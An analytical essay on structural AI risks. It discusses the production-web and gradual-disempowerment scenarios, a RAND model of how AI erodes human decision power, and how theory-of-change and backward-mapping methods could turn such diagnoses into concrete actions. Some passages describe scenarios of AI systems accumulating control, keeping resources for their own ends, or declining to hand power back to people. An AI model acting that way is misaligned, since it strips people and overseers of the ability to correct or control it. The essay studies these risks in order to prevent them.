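# From diagnosing structural AI risks to naming who must do what: theories of change and where they break

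## Structural AI risks and theories of change

A structural AI risk comes from the incentives and institutions around artificial intelligence, and can arise even if no system malfunctions and nobody intends harm. A bank adds a little to such a risk when it hands its lending decisions to software because rival banks lend faster. A state that slowly stopped needing its citizens' work and taxes would be a very large example. Research on these risks mostly produces diagnoses, which are claims about what causes a risk and how.

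A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why people expect an activity to lead to a result, including the assumptions behind that expectation. Evaluators of American anti-poverty programmes popularised the idea in the 1990s, and charities, foundations and aid agencies now use it to plan their work and check whether it had any effect.

The literatures on structural AI risks and theories of change have rarely drawn on each other. But structural risks need something like a theory of change more than most problems do, because there is usually no single culprit who could be told to stop.

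### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long divided dangers into misuse and accidents. In cases of misuse, people use AI unethically, as when a fraudster sends faked voice recordings. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both perspectives focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The causal chain is often much longer, so policies could interrupt it at more points.

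Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped bring about a war that few governments wanted, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

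Someone who thinks about misuse wants to stop or deter a malicious person, and someone who thinks about accidents wants a more careful engineer. Both expect the danger to fall if one agent behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations the danger would stay about the same whatever one agent did. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

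The structure in which people act shapes AI, and AI can change that structure in turn. Analysts have worked out the example of nuclear deterrence in the most detail. Deterrence holds as long as each side believes that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and have reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Any war that followed need not involve an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see similar mechanisms in the economy, where AI might favor very large firms or make it more attractive to replace workers with capital.

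Existing structures also shape what people do with AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

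The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a case of structural risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, gives the most sensible way to handle this overlap. Structure is first of all a perspective on any risk, so asking what share of AI risk is "structural" makes little sense. One can instead ask how much incentives matter in a given case, and how far changing them would reduce the danger compared with other measures. A reply to the post went further and called the extra category mostly a confusing abstraction, since harm usually comes from some mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. That seems right as a matter of classification, but the term is still a useful label for cases where incentives are the main cause. Advice aimed at one firm or one engineer is least likely to help in those cases.

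### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify society-wide harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they intended it. The first of their six types, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology for which no one is uniquely accountable. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible.

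Their fictional example is the "production web". Competing software firms sell assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their job, and companies in almost every industry automate management, in some cases up to the chief executive. Living standards rise in most countries, and many of the people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, so few people have reason to object. Companies that insist on keeping human workers at the center of their operations fall behind because they cannot match the prices of automated competitors. Eventually, almost every company has automated fully or closed.

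The automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Eventually, a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. The companies then no longer depend on people as workers or customers, and they have no business reason to protect human well-being. Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down without enormous loss.

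The first half of the story depends on competitive delegation, in which people hand decisions to AI because those who keep humans in charge fall behind their rivals. The harm in the second half comes from the closed loop, which requires much more than delegation because whole industries have to run without human labour, human customers or human permission. Someone could find competitive delegation convincing and still doubt that the loop would ever close.

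An earlier version of the story appeared in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which collects scenarios where humanity dies out without any single human or machine agency causing it. In a later retelling, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), several governments pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. Other countries immediately offer tax incentives to the automated companies, which leave or stop trading with the strict countries, and voters blame their politicians for the lost jobs and revenue. A state that tries to correct the race between firms therefore ends up competing with other states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the same logic in military planning. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected his country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained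 an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Critch and Russell offer the story as an illustration, and none of this is evidence that it will come true. Its weakest part is probably the claim that firms with people in charge must lose. Whether they lose depends on how much human judgement costs, how much it adds, and whether customers, insurers or courts insist on it, all of which will vary by industry.

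*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects public statements by leading AI developers that tens of thousands of AI agents are working inside their companies at any given time, and cites an OpenAI report of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. According to the paper, delegation to AI now extends to decision-making. These figures cover a few unusual companies and show how much work has moved to machines. They don't establish whether competition forced the move, or whether a developer that held back would have fallen behind.

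### Gradual disempowerment

The production web is mostly about companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over all three step by step as AI replaces their participation. No AI system has to seize power, and no sudden jump in capabilities has to occur. The argument has six claims:

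1. People live within large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which human action influences and which shape everyone's future. At present these systems are fairly well "aligned", in the sense that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought in order to function.
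3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power can buy favorable regulation, for example, and the regulation then creates more economic power.
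6. If several systems drift in this way together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to secure their own survival.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim. Explicit control is easy to recognise because people exercise it deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and taking jobs that suit their values. Implicit alignment is harder to see because it requires no deliberate action. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because many farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply coffee to people with money, and customers have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work instead, then by default most income would no longer go to workers,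 and producers would have less reason to supply what workers want.

A similar argument applies to states. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines in place of soldiers and police could keep holding elections but have much less reason to care about the results.

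The nearest thing to an observed case is the rentier state, a country that gets more of its revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxing its people. Such governments tend to be more independent of their citizens, as the hypothesis predicts. But they still rely on human soldiers and administrators, so their dependence is only weakened, and they offer little evidence of what happens when it disappears. Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen its absence. For the same reason, nobody has seen the predicted consequences. The paper gives a causal argument with historical parallels, and a reader who thinks that laws and property rights could protect people even if their labour were no longer needed will reject the third claim.

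Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to keep another in check shifts the burden between them. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state can tax the AI companies and share out the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income just as the state came to depend less on them. They also think disempowerment could be hard to notice. In what they call relative disempowerment, output grows and people may stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, so measures such as GDP would look excellent.

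### Where theories of change come from

People trying to reduce poverty had faced a related difficulty long before AI researchers asked how harm could arise without a culprit. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American foundations began to fund "comprehensive community initiatives", programmes that worked on schools, health care, housing and jobs in one neighbourhood at the same time. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Ford Foundation each sponsored one. Standard evaluation methods suited these programmes poorly because so many things changed at once, and changed differently in each place.

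Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) came out of a roundtable on the problem convened by the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation. Weiss, an evaluation researcher, argued that every social programme rests on theories about how and why it will work, even if nobody has written them down. She argued that evaluators should spell out these theories in as much detail as possible, then test them step by step to see which assumptions hold and where the others fail.

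Her example is a training course meant to get disadvantaged young people into work by teaching job skills and habits such as turning up on time. For it to succeed, the young people must hear about it, sign up, keep attending, learn what the trainers teach and then look for work. Jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby, employers must be willing to hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay in those jobs. Each step can fail, which helps explain why even the best programmes of this sort raised employment among participants by perhaps only 5 to 10 percent.

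These steps rest on a larger assumption that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. Weiss offered a rival theory, that the wider economy may have too few decent entry-level jobs. If so, the course could go perfectly in the classroom and barely change the number of people in work. Her theory is in effect a structural diagnosis, and accepting it would mean spending the money elsewhere.

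Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, turned the idea into a procedure and proposed three tests of a good theory. It should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense support the steps; doable with the money, people and political backing available; and testable, meaning specific enough for an evaluator to track. In their experience, people agreed easily on distant goals, which were too broad to be controversial, and could say what they would do first. People had the most trouble with the steps in between, and when asked what an initiative would be doing in its fifth year, they often put off answering until the fourth.

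### Output, outcome, impact and assumption

The vocabulary has since settled, at least formally. The usual reference is the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also sets standards for evaluating foreign aid. The example of a fire brigade that fits free smoke alarms is enough to explain the main terms.

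| Term | Meaning | Smoke-alarm scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the project itself produces | The brigade fits alarms in 500 homes |
| Outcome | What others do differently because of it | Residents keep the alarms working and leave when one sounds |
| Impact | The final change in the world | Fewer people die in house fires |
| Assumption | A condition outside the planner's control that must hold for one link to lead to the next | Residents do not take out the batteries after burning the toast |

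The brigade controls the output, as the OECD glossary's definition of the term requires, but the outcome depends on the residents. The glossary defines outcomes more broadly than the table does, as all short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs, though it notes that these are often changes in what institutions and people are able to do. Impacts also include harmful and unintended effects, so it would count as an impact if residents trusted the alarms so much that they grew careless with candles.

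The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* describes an assumption broadly, as a hypothesis about factors or risks that could affect the progress or success of a project. The table's narrower wording is more useful for planning because it ties each assumption to a particular link between rows. The link from output to outcome depends on the batteries. The link from outcome to impact depends on the deadly fires breaking out in the sort of homes that the brigade visited.

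The approach spread from neighbourhood programmes to public health, human rights work and international development. Funders used it to plan their own giving and to ask applicants how a grant would achieve its aims. Ten years after a 1997 chapter by Weiss, Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that the use of programme theory was commonplace and often simplistic. The term's meaning blurred as it became popular, and some organisations now apply it to a logframe, a planning table that fixes a project's goals and indicators in advance. Weiss had warned against grandiose promises, since evaluators had completed only a few large theory-based studies. A theory of change can show a planner which beliefs a project depends on, but those beliefs may still be false.

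### A diagnosis with nobody to address

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They still conclude that intervention is possible, and they list approaches that range from measuring human influence to taxing AI revenues. Critch and Russell likewise end their story by calling for regulatory foresight and coordination.

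Suppose a research group takes the first of these suggestions and publishes a yearly index of how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The output is the index, and the hoped-for impact is that people keep their influence over the economy. The row between them is blank because the diagnosis does not identify who would have to read the index and act differently as a result. A chief executive who restores human review may lose business to a competitor, and a minister who requires it may see the industry move abroad. Each can argue, with some justification, that acting alone would change very little, which is also true according to the diagnosis. An accurate account of a structural risk can therefore leave everyone who reads it without a specific action to take.

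## What a diagnosis must say before anyone can act on it

Suppose banks let software decide on loans mainly because their rivals do. A regulator who accepted this diagnosis still wouldn't know what to change. She would need to know how competition leads a particular bank to remove a loan officer, and whether anyone could change any step in that process.

A cause is something that makes a difference to the result. A mechanism is the process that connects the cause to the result. A lever is something an identifiable actor can change to alter the cause. Writers on structural risk often establish a cause, sketch a mechanism and then call for action as if the lever were obvious.

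### Causes that nobody can change

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on bad weather, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the change has to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a useless drug is not surgical in this sense if the experience of being treated helps them recover, because the drug itself did not cause the recovery.

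Some philosophers had tied causation to what a free human agent could bring about, so they struggled to explain how the moon's gravity causes the tides, since nobody can adjust the moon. Interventionists avoid this problem by counting any change with the right causal features as an intervention, whether or not a person could make it. Woodward (2015), who helped develop the account, defends it as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is, which is enough for a planner.

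Competition between banks is a cause in this sense. If it vanished and everything else stayed the same, banks would probably keep more loan officers. But nobody can remove competition without changing anything else. A government could end it by merging all the banks into one, but that would also put every loan in the country under a single management that could automate them all. What happened to the loan officers after the merger would therefore be weak evidence of how competition had affected them.

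Competition consists of things people do, so it can be broken into smaller causes, some of which people can change. A regulator who is told only that the problem is "competition" could easily choose the wrong rule. Perhaps a bank is losing customers because its officers take nine days to decide on a loan and its rival's software takes nine minutes. A regulator could then impose a waiting period on large loans, so that speed no longer gave the rival an advantage. Or perhaps customers don't mind waiting, but investors object to the wage bill. A waiting period wouldn't change the wage bill, and making banks liable for bad automated decisions might do more.

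### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, take this kind of breakdown furthest in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

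Imagine that a bank's five loan officers decide by majority vote. Any three can approve a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people each. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could change this picture:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part. If the bank automates part of the work and abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three officers can approve a loan. The ten minimal coalitions shrink to three, with two people in each.
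- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems join the deciding group. If the bank gives those two seats to software, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, so their number and size show no change. But nine of the ten now include an AI, and the people can approve a loan without one only if all three agree.
- **AI agenda control:** AI decides which options people see. All five officers keep their seats, but software reads 500 applications and forwards 40. Anyone who looked only at the final vote would find the original committee intact. The change appears only if one counts the screening as part of the decision, since no loan can then go through without the software.

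Each of these requires action from a different person. Managers abolish seats, so a board or a regulator could require a minimum number of people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such minimums for high-stakes areas, including democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Whoever writes a committee's rules decides whether an AI system gets a vote. In a company that may be the directors, and in a public body it may be the legislature.

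Requiring a minimum number of people to take part in a decision would not address agenda control, because the bank with the screening software already has five officers voting. A campaign to keep "a human in the loop" could therefore succeed at every bank in the country without affecting agenda control. The person to approach may be the manager who buys the software. She could require the supplier to record the applications the software rejects and send the officers a random sample of them.

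The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using it to judge how close a group has come to the point of no return. A human dictator would also fit that definition, so the measure needs to be paired with a record of who is in the coalition. Even with that record, the counts measure only changes in influence, and whether people are worse off has to be argued separately.

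### Signs that people are losing influence

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux suggests some simpler things to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. He cares most about trends, because thousands of decisions to delegate can together leave nobody deciding anything, even if each one makes sense.

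The override rate is easy to misread. If loan officers rejected 12% of the software's recommendations last year and 2% this year, the software may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking them. If the time they spend on each case also fell from twenty minutes to forty seconds, the second explanation would be more likely. An auditor could check by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the officers catch. The override rate is also a poor guide to agenda control, since officers can't overrule rejections the software doesn't show them.

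Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people who lost their influence to AI might not recover it. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to assess whether they could still restore human decision-making. A bank could test this by switching off its lending software for a week. RAND was still developing its own "agency audits" in June 2026, so these measures have no track record yet.

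### The missing resistance

The RAND model describes how people lose influence but explains less about why they would accept it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios go wrong on this point. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that the only feedback loops in both scenarios are ones that make matters worse. People in them watch their own decline without organising against it.

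Jedlička expects workers threatened by AI to fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička adds that people act on their interpretation of events. For example, depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it. A widely believed diagnosis of AI risk could likewise start a movement that changes the outcome.

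Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI law than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly than either. Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks and shaped the industry from then on. If he is right, a diagnosis needs to name a place and perhaps a date, because a policy tool available in Brussels may not exist in Washington, and a choice about technical standards may be open for only a few years.

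His critique makes an uninterrupted slide into disempowerment look less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about workers and soldiers gives them a good reply. If machines replaced both, people could be as angry as ever, but strikes and mutinies would no longer give them much power. Jedlička thinks they pass over conflict too quickly when they assume that an AI-equipped security force could hold off a revolution. Much of the disagreement is about whether people will organise while employers and governments still need them. Nobody knows, but the reply gives a reason to look first for means of influence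 that depend on human labour, since those may disappear first.

### Who exactly loses?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post of self-described rough notes, raises a different doubt, arguing that even if wages disappeared, income from capital would still go to its human owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages down to subsistence level, or governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would also keep shaping culture through what they watch and buy.

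The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid their own ruin, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them. The post therefore argues that most of the danger is likely to come either from misaligned AI, whose goals its makers did not intend, or from a few people gaining extreme power over everyone else. By its estimate, all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either alternative. That number is only a guess, but the distinction between these outcomes matters a great deal for finding a way to intervene.

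If people are making fewer and fewer decisions, any of the three problems could be the cause. If it is misalignment, engineers at AI companies are the obvious people to approach. If a few owners are taking everything, legislators who write tax and property law matter more. If competition is harming even the owners, they need an agreement with one another. The post argues that the gradual disempowerment argument is too abstract to settle such questions, and calls for concrete examples of harmful things that firms or states would have strong incentives to do, such as ceasing to produce food. This is a fair request, since without such examples it is hard to know whose incentives to change.

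To make the strongest case it can for the scenario, the post imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. Buyers want whatever gives them an edge over other people. They come to believe it is acceptable for AI systems to keep some resources for their own ends, because the belief excuses what the buyers are already doing. People who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. This also partly answers Jedlička, since people's interpretations of AI could speed up delegation as easily as slow it down. He grants something similar when he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

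According to the post, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond, with better evidence and help from AI. That is reasonable where people can undo what they have done. It is less reassuring for a bank that let its loan officers go ten years ago, because it may have nobody left who knows how to judge a loan.

### What a remedy would disturb

As Kulveit and colleagues warned, taxing AI income and sharing it out would make citizens depend on a state that needed them less. A person who could once leave a bad employer for a better one would get most of her income from one source, the government. The policy would make her richer, but she would have to rely more on voting to protect her.

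*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off between one party's control and another's. Voters control a government by limiting what it can do without losing office, so a measure that strengthens the government's control may weaken theirs. This trade-off is not inevitable, and several parties can lose control together. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one supplier could hit many firms at once.

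If control is not zero-sum, some remedies may take less control away from people than others. For example, a legislature could give citizens shares in AI companies instead of a yearly payment. Citizens would then depend less on each year's budget and more on courts willing to protect small shareholders. They would still depend on the state to some extent, but a government might find it harder to take away property than to reduce a payment.

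Interventionists can imagine changing one thing while holding everything else fixed, but governments can almost never do this in practice. A diagnosis therefore has to include what else an intervention would change. Suppose a regulator orders every bank to keep five loan officers on its lending committee. The banks still want to make decisions quickly, and the cheapest way to speed up five people is to let software narrow down what they see. The regulator would have stopped human disenfranchisement but encouraged agenda control, and an inspector who only counted the officers would not detect the problem.

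## Working backwards from the risk to an actor and an action

A bank supervisor who wants people to keep some say over lending could start from that result and ask what would have to happen just before it, then what would have to happen before that, until she reaches something a particular person could do. This takes longer than starting with things she already knows how to do, such as publishing guidance or funding a study, and hoping they help, but she may discover that the study would change nothing.

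The procedure has four steps:

1. State the end condition, which is what would be true of the world if the risk had gone down.
2. Ask what must be true just before that.
3. Repeat the question until the answer is a named actor performing a named act.
4. Write down the actor's power to do it, the actor's reason for doing it, and the assumption behind each link.

Suppose the end condition is that in 2035 loan officers still overrule their bank's software when they have good grounds. Working backwards might give this chain:

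- Officers can overrule the software only if they see applications it has rejected and have the time and skill to judge them. This assumes that a skilled officer with enough time would sometimes disagree with it.
- Officers see those applications only if their bank passes some on, keeps training staff and allows perhaps twenty minutes for each case. This assumes that managers don't mark officers down for being slow.
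- Banks will pay for all this only if it doesn't cost them much business. This assumes that customers can't easily borrow from a lender that skips the review.
- No bank loses much business to another if the supervisor requires all of them to have officers review a random sample of rejected applications.

The last line names an actor and an action. The supervisor has power over banks because she can take away their licences. She might act because politicians blame her when banks fail, and software from a single supplier could misjudge thousands of loans in the same way. She needn't care about gradual disempowerment, which helps because preventing it is probably not one of her duties.

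The chain could also break because online lenders without a bank licence could skip the review and take the banks' customers. Parliament would then have to extend the supervisor's authority before her rule could work, which would make legislators the first actors in the chain.

### Elmore's backward mapping

The usual name for this method comes from *Backward mapping*, by the policy researcher Richard Elmore (1979). In it, he complained that the most influential studies of how governments carry out policies gave "desultory and strategically vague" advice on anticipating problems. He contrasted backward mapping with forward mapping, in which planners start at the top with what a policymaker intends, set out what each level of government should do, and end with the result by which to judge the policy. Planners who work this way assume that the people at the top control what happens below them.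 In backward mapping, planners start with the specific behaviour that makes a policy necessary, then move up through the organisations involved, asking what each could do about that behaviour and what resources it would need.

A forward mapper might start with a law that requires "meaningful human oversight" of lending. The ministry drafts regulations, the supervisor issues guidance, and each bank writes a policy and appoints someone to sign it. Even if all of this goes to plan, loan officers may still have only forty seconds for each case. A backward mapper would start with a loan officer and ask why she has so little time. If the reason is a daily quota set by the branch manager, then that quota, which the law's drafters had not considered, has to change.

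Planning from the bottom has a weakness too, because someone who starts at the officer's desk may treat the existing laws as fixed. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) illustrates the top-down approach with a framework that Sabatier had developed with Daniel Mazmanian. One of the framework's questions is how a policy was reformulated over time in the light of experience, which is hard to see from one desk in one year. Elmore himself later wrote about using both directions together, which seems sensible. The supervisor could work backwards to find the quota, then forwards to check whether she has the legal authority to limit it.

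How far back to trace a risk is a matter of judgement. The actor closest to the harm is usually the easiest to find, but may be the wrong one to approach. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy. But going further back adds steps between the action and the harm, and any of them can fail.

Elmore's method works best when a single chain of organisations connects the policymaker to the behaviour, as with a supervisor, a bank and a loan officer. Gradual disempowerment would involve millions of decisions in companies, ministries and homes, so the planner has no single behaviour to start from. The planner has to pick one piece, such as lending, and accept an equally narrow end condition.

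Connell and Kubisch begin with a long-term outcome, which need not be anyone's behaviour. They work back to the outcomes just before it, then to earlier ones, then to activities, and then ask what resources these need. If there isn't enough money or staff and nobody can find more, they would cut back the outcomes first and the activities second. That order prevents a small project from keeping a large goal. For example, a group with only enough money and staff to study three banks would have to stop claiming to protect human influence over the economy.

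### Necessary and sufficient links

A link is necessary if the next step can't happen without it, and sufficient if the next step will happen once it is in place. Loan officers need to see an application to review it properly, but seeing it isn't sufficient, because an officer with forty seconds to review it will probably agree with whatever the software recommends.

It is easy to show that something is necessary and then plan as if it were sufficient. A project that ends with "policymakers understand the risk" makes this mistake. A minister probably has to understand gradual disempowerment before she legislates against it, but she could understand it perfectly and still decide that the jobs in her constituency matter more.

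Connell and Kubisch ask planners for the conditions that are "necessary and sufficient" for each outcome, and the Aspen Institute's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change* likewise asks for all the required early and intermediate outcomes. One condition is rarely sufficient alone, so in practice the planner looks for a set of conditions that are sufficient together. In the lending case, that set would include the sample of rejected applications, the twenty minutes, the training and some protection for officers who disagree.

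Some links are useful but not necessary. If courts made banks compensate people whom their software wrongly rejected, banks might introduce human review without an order from the supervisor. She could then drop her rule, or keep it in case the courts proved too slow.

If trouble in one system spreads to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the set of actions sufficient to address the whole risk would be enormous. Every bank could have excellent human review while the government no longer needed its citizens for anything. The review would still be worthwhile, and the supervisor could claim that it protects people's influence over lending, but any larger claim would need much more evidence.

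Connell and Kubisch's three tests, whether a theory is plausible, doable and testable, are best applied to one link at a time. In their education example, a neighbourhood initiative sets up a task force, the task force gets schools to change how they work, and pupils then do better. Research on school reform gives good reason to think that the right changes would help pupils, but the evidence that a task force could bring about those changes is much weaker. Someone who asked only whether the whole theory was plausible could easily overlook this weakness because the evidence for the other link is good.

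The lending chain has a similar imbalance. Officers with time and information would plausibly catch some bad decisions, and a bank could test this within a month by planting errors. It is much less certain that the supervisor would impose the rule, and no experiment on loan officers would settle that. She would also need inspectors who could tell a real review from a quick click, so she may not be able to enforce the rule with her current staff.

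Knowledge from only one field can distort a chain too. Connell and Kubisch imagine an initiative to reduce crime. Law enforcement would advise putting more police on the streets, urban planners would advise tearing down abandoned houses, and residents might point out the local drug dealers. If only engineers worked on a chain for AI, it would probably end with an action for engineers to take.

### Four proposals for limiting disempowerment

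Kulveit and colleagues list a range of responses to gradual disempowerment, and four of them are specific enough to try the method on. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions. They could tax AI revenue progressively and spend the money on redistribution and on subsidies for human participation in key sectors. Cultural norms could support human influence. People could have AI delegates that would faithfully argue for their interests and cope with competition that moves too fast for humans.

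In the table, "implied" marks an entry that a proposal's wording suggests but does not state, and "blank" marks an entry that the reader would have to supply.

| Proposal | Actor | Act | Power | Reason to act | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated human oversight | Implied: lawmakers or regulators | Require human oversight of critical decisions | Implied: legal authority | Blank | AI gains less influence |
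| Taxes on AI revenue | Implied: governments | Tax the revenue, redistribute it and subsidise human participation | Implied: power to tax | Blank | People get income and keep a role in key sectors |
| Cultural norms | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | People oppose AI that is too autonomous or too little accountable |
| AI delegates | Implied: AI developers | Build delegates that represent people faithfully | Implied: technical skill | Blank | People's interests keep a voice in fast competition |

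Kulveit and colleagues describe the expected effect of each proposal but give no reason for anyone to act on it. This shouldn't count too heavily against them, since they offer the list as broad categories of intervention and spend most of their effort on the diagnosis. They also acknowledge that actors might hold back because the first three proposals would often mean giving up something valuable. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A company might delegate to AI whatever the law required. If only some countries adopted such measures, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people had lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones, and think that success will depend on international coordination.

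Their point about circumvention can help in designing an oversight rule. If the temptation to cheat grows with the cost of complying, rules should last longest where human review costs little compared with what is at stake. A company rarely closes a factory or buys a rival, and a week of human deliberation adds little to the cost of either. Reviewing every small loan would cost far more for each pound at risk. Someone would therefore have to write a short list of what counts as "critical decisions".

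The tax on AI revenue is the easiest proposal to justify to governments. Many of them depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AI reduced total wages, finance ministers would need other revenue even if they weren't worried about disempowerment. Employers also pay social contributions on their staff and face minimum-wage laws, while AI systems carry few comparable costs, so a minister could present the tax as ending an unfair advantage. But neither argument justifies spending the money on keeping people in key sectors, which treasury officials may see as paying more for worse work. That spending is a separate proposal, harder to justify than the tax, and needs its own supporters. Governments would also have to define AI revenue. If software screens a bank's loans and people sign them, it isn't clear how much of the interest counts.

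The row for cultural norms is nearly empty because a norm results from what many people do, and the proposal doesn't specify what any of them should do. A medical association, for example, could discipline doctors who sign diagnoses without examining the patient, since it has power over its members and a reason to protect their standing. But Kulveit and colleagues note that some people are already pushing the other way, trying out of self-interest to reduce the stigma against romantic or otherwise intense relationships with AI. A campaign for a norm should expect opponents who care more than its supporters do.

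The warnings about circumvention and uneven adoption apply to limits on AI. AI delegates are different because people need not give anything up to use one, and they might be glad to have one that got them a better loan. It is less clear who would build a delegate that stayed loyal to its user. A company that earned commissions from banks would have a reason to steer borrowers towards those banks. A legislature could impose a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients, but this would add another actor to the chain, and a court or an inspector would need some way to detect a disloyal delegate.

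Suppose all of this worked, and a borrower's AI delegate settled her loan with the bank's software in two seconds. She would get good terms, but no person on either side would have made a decision. Whether that is a success depends on the end condition the planners chose. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. Until someone describes one, planners may each work backwards correctly but from different end conditions.

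### The work between problems and proposals

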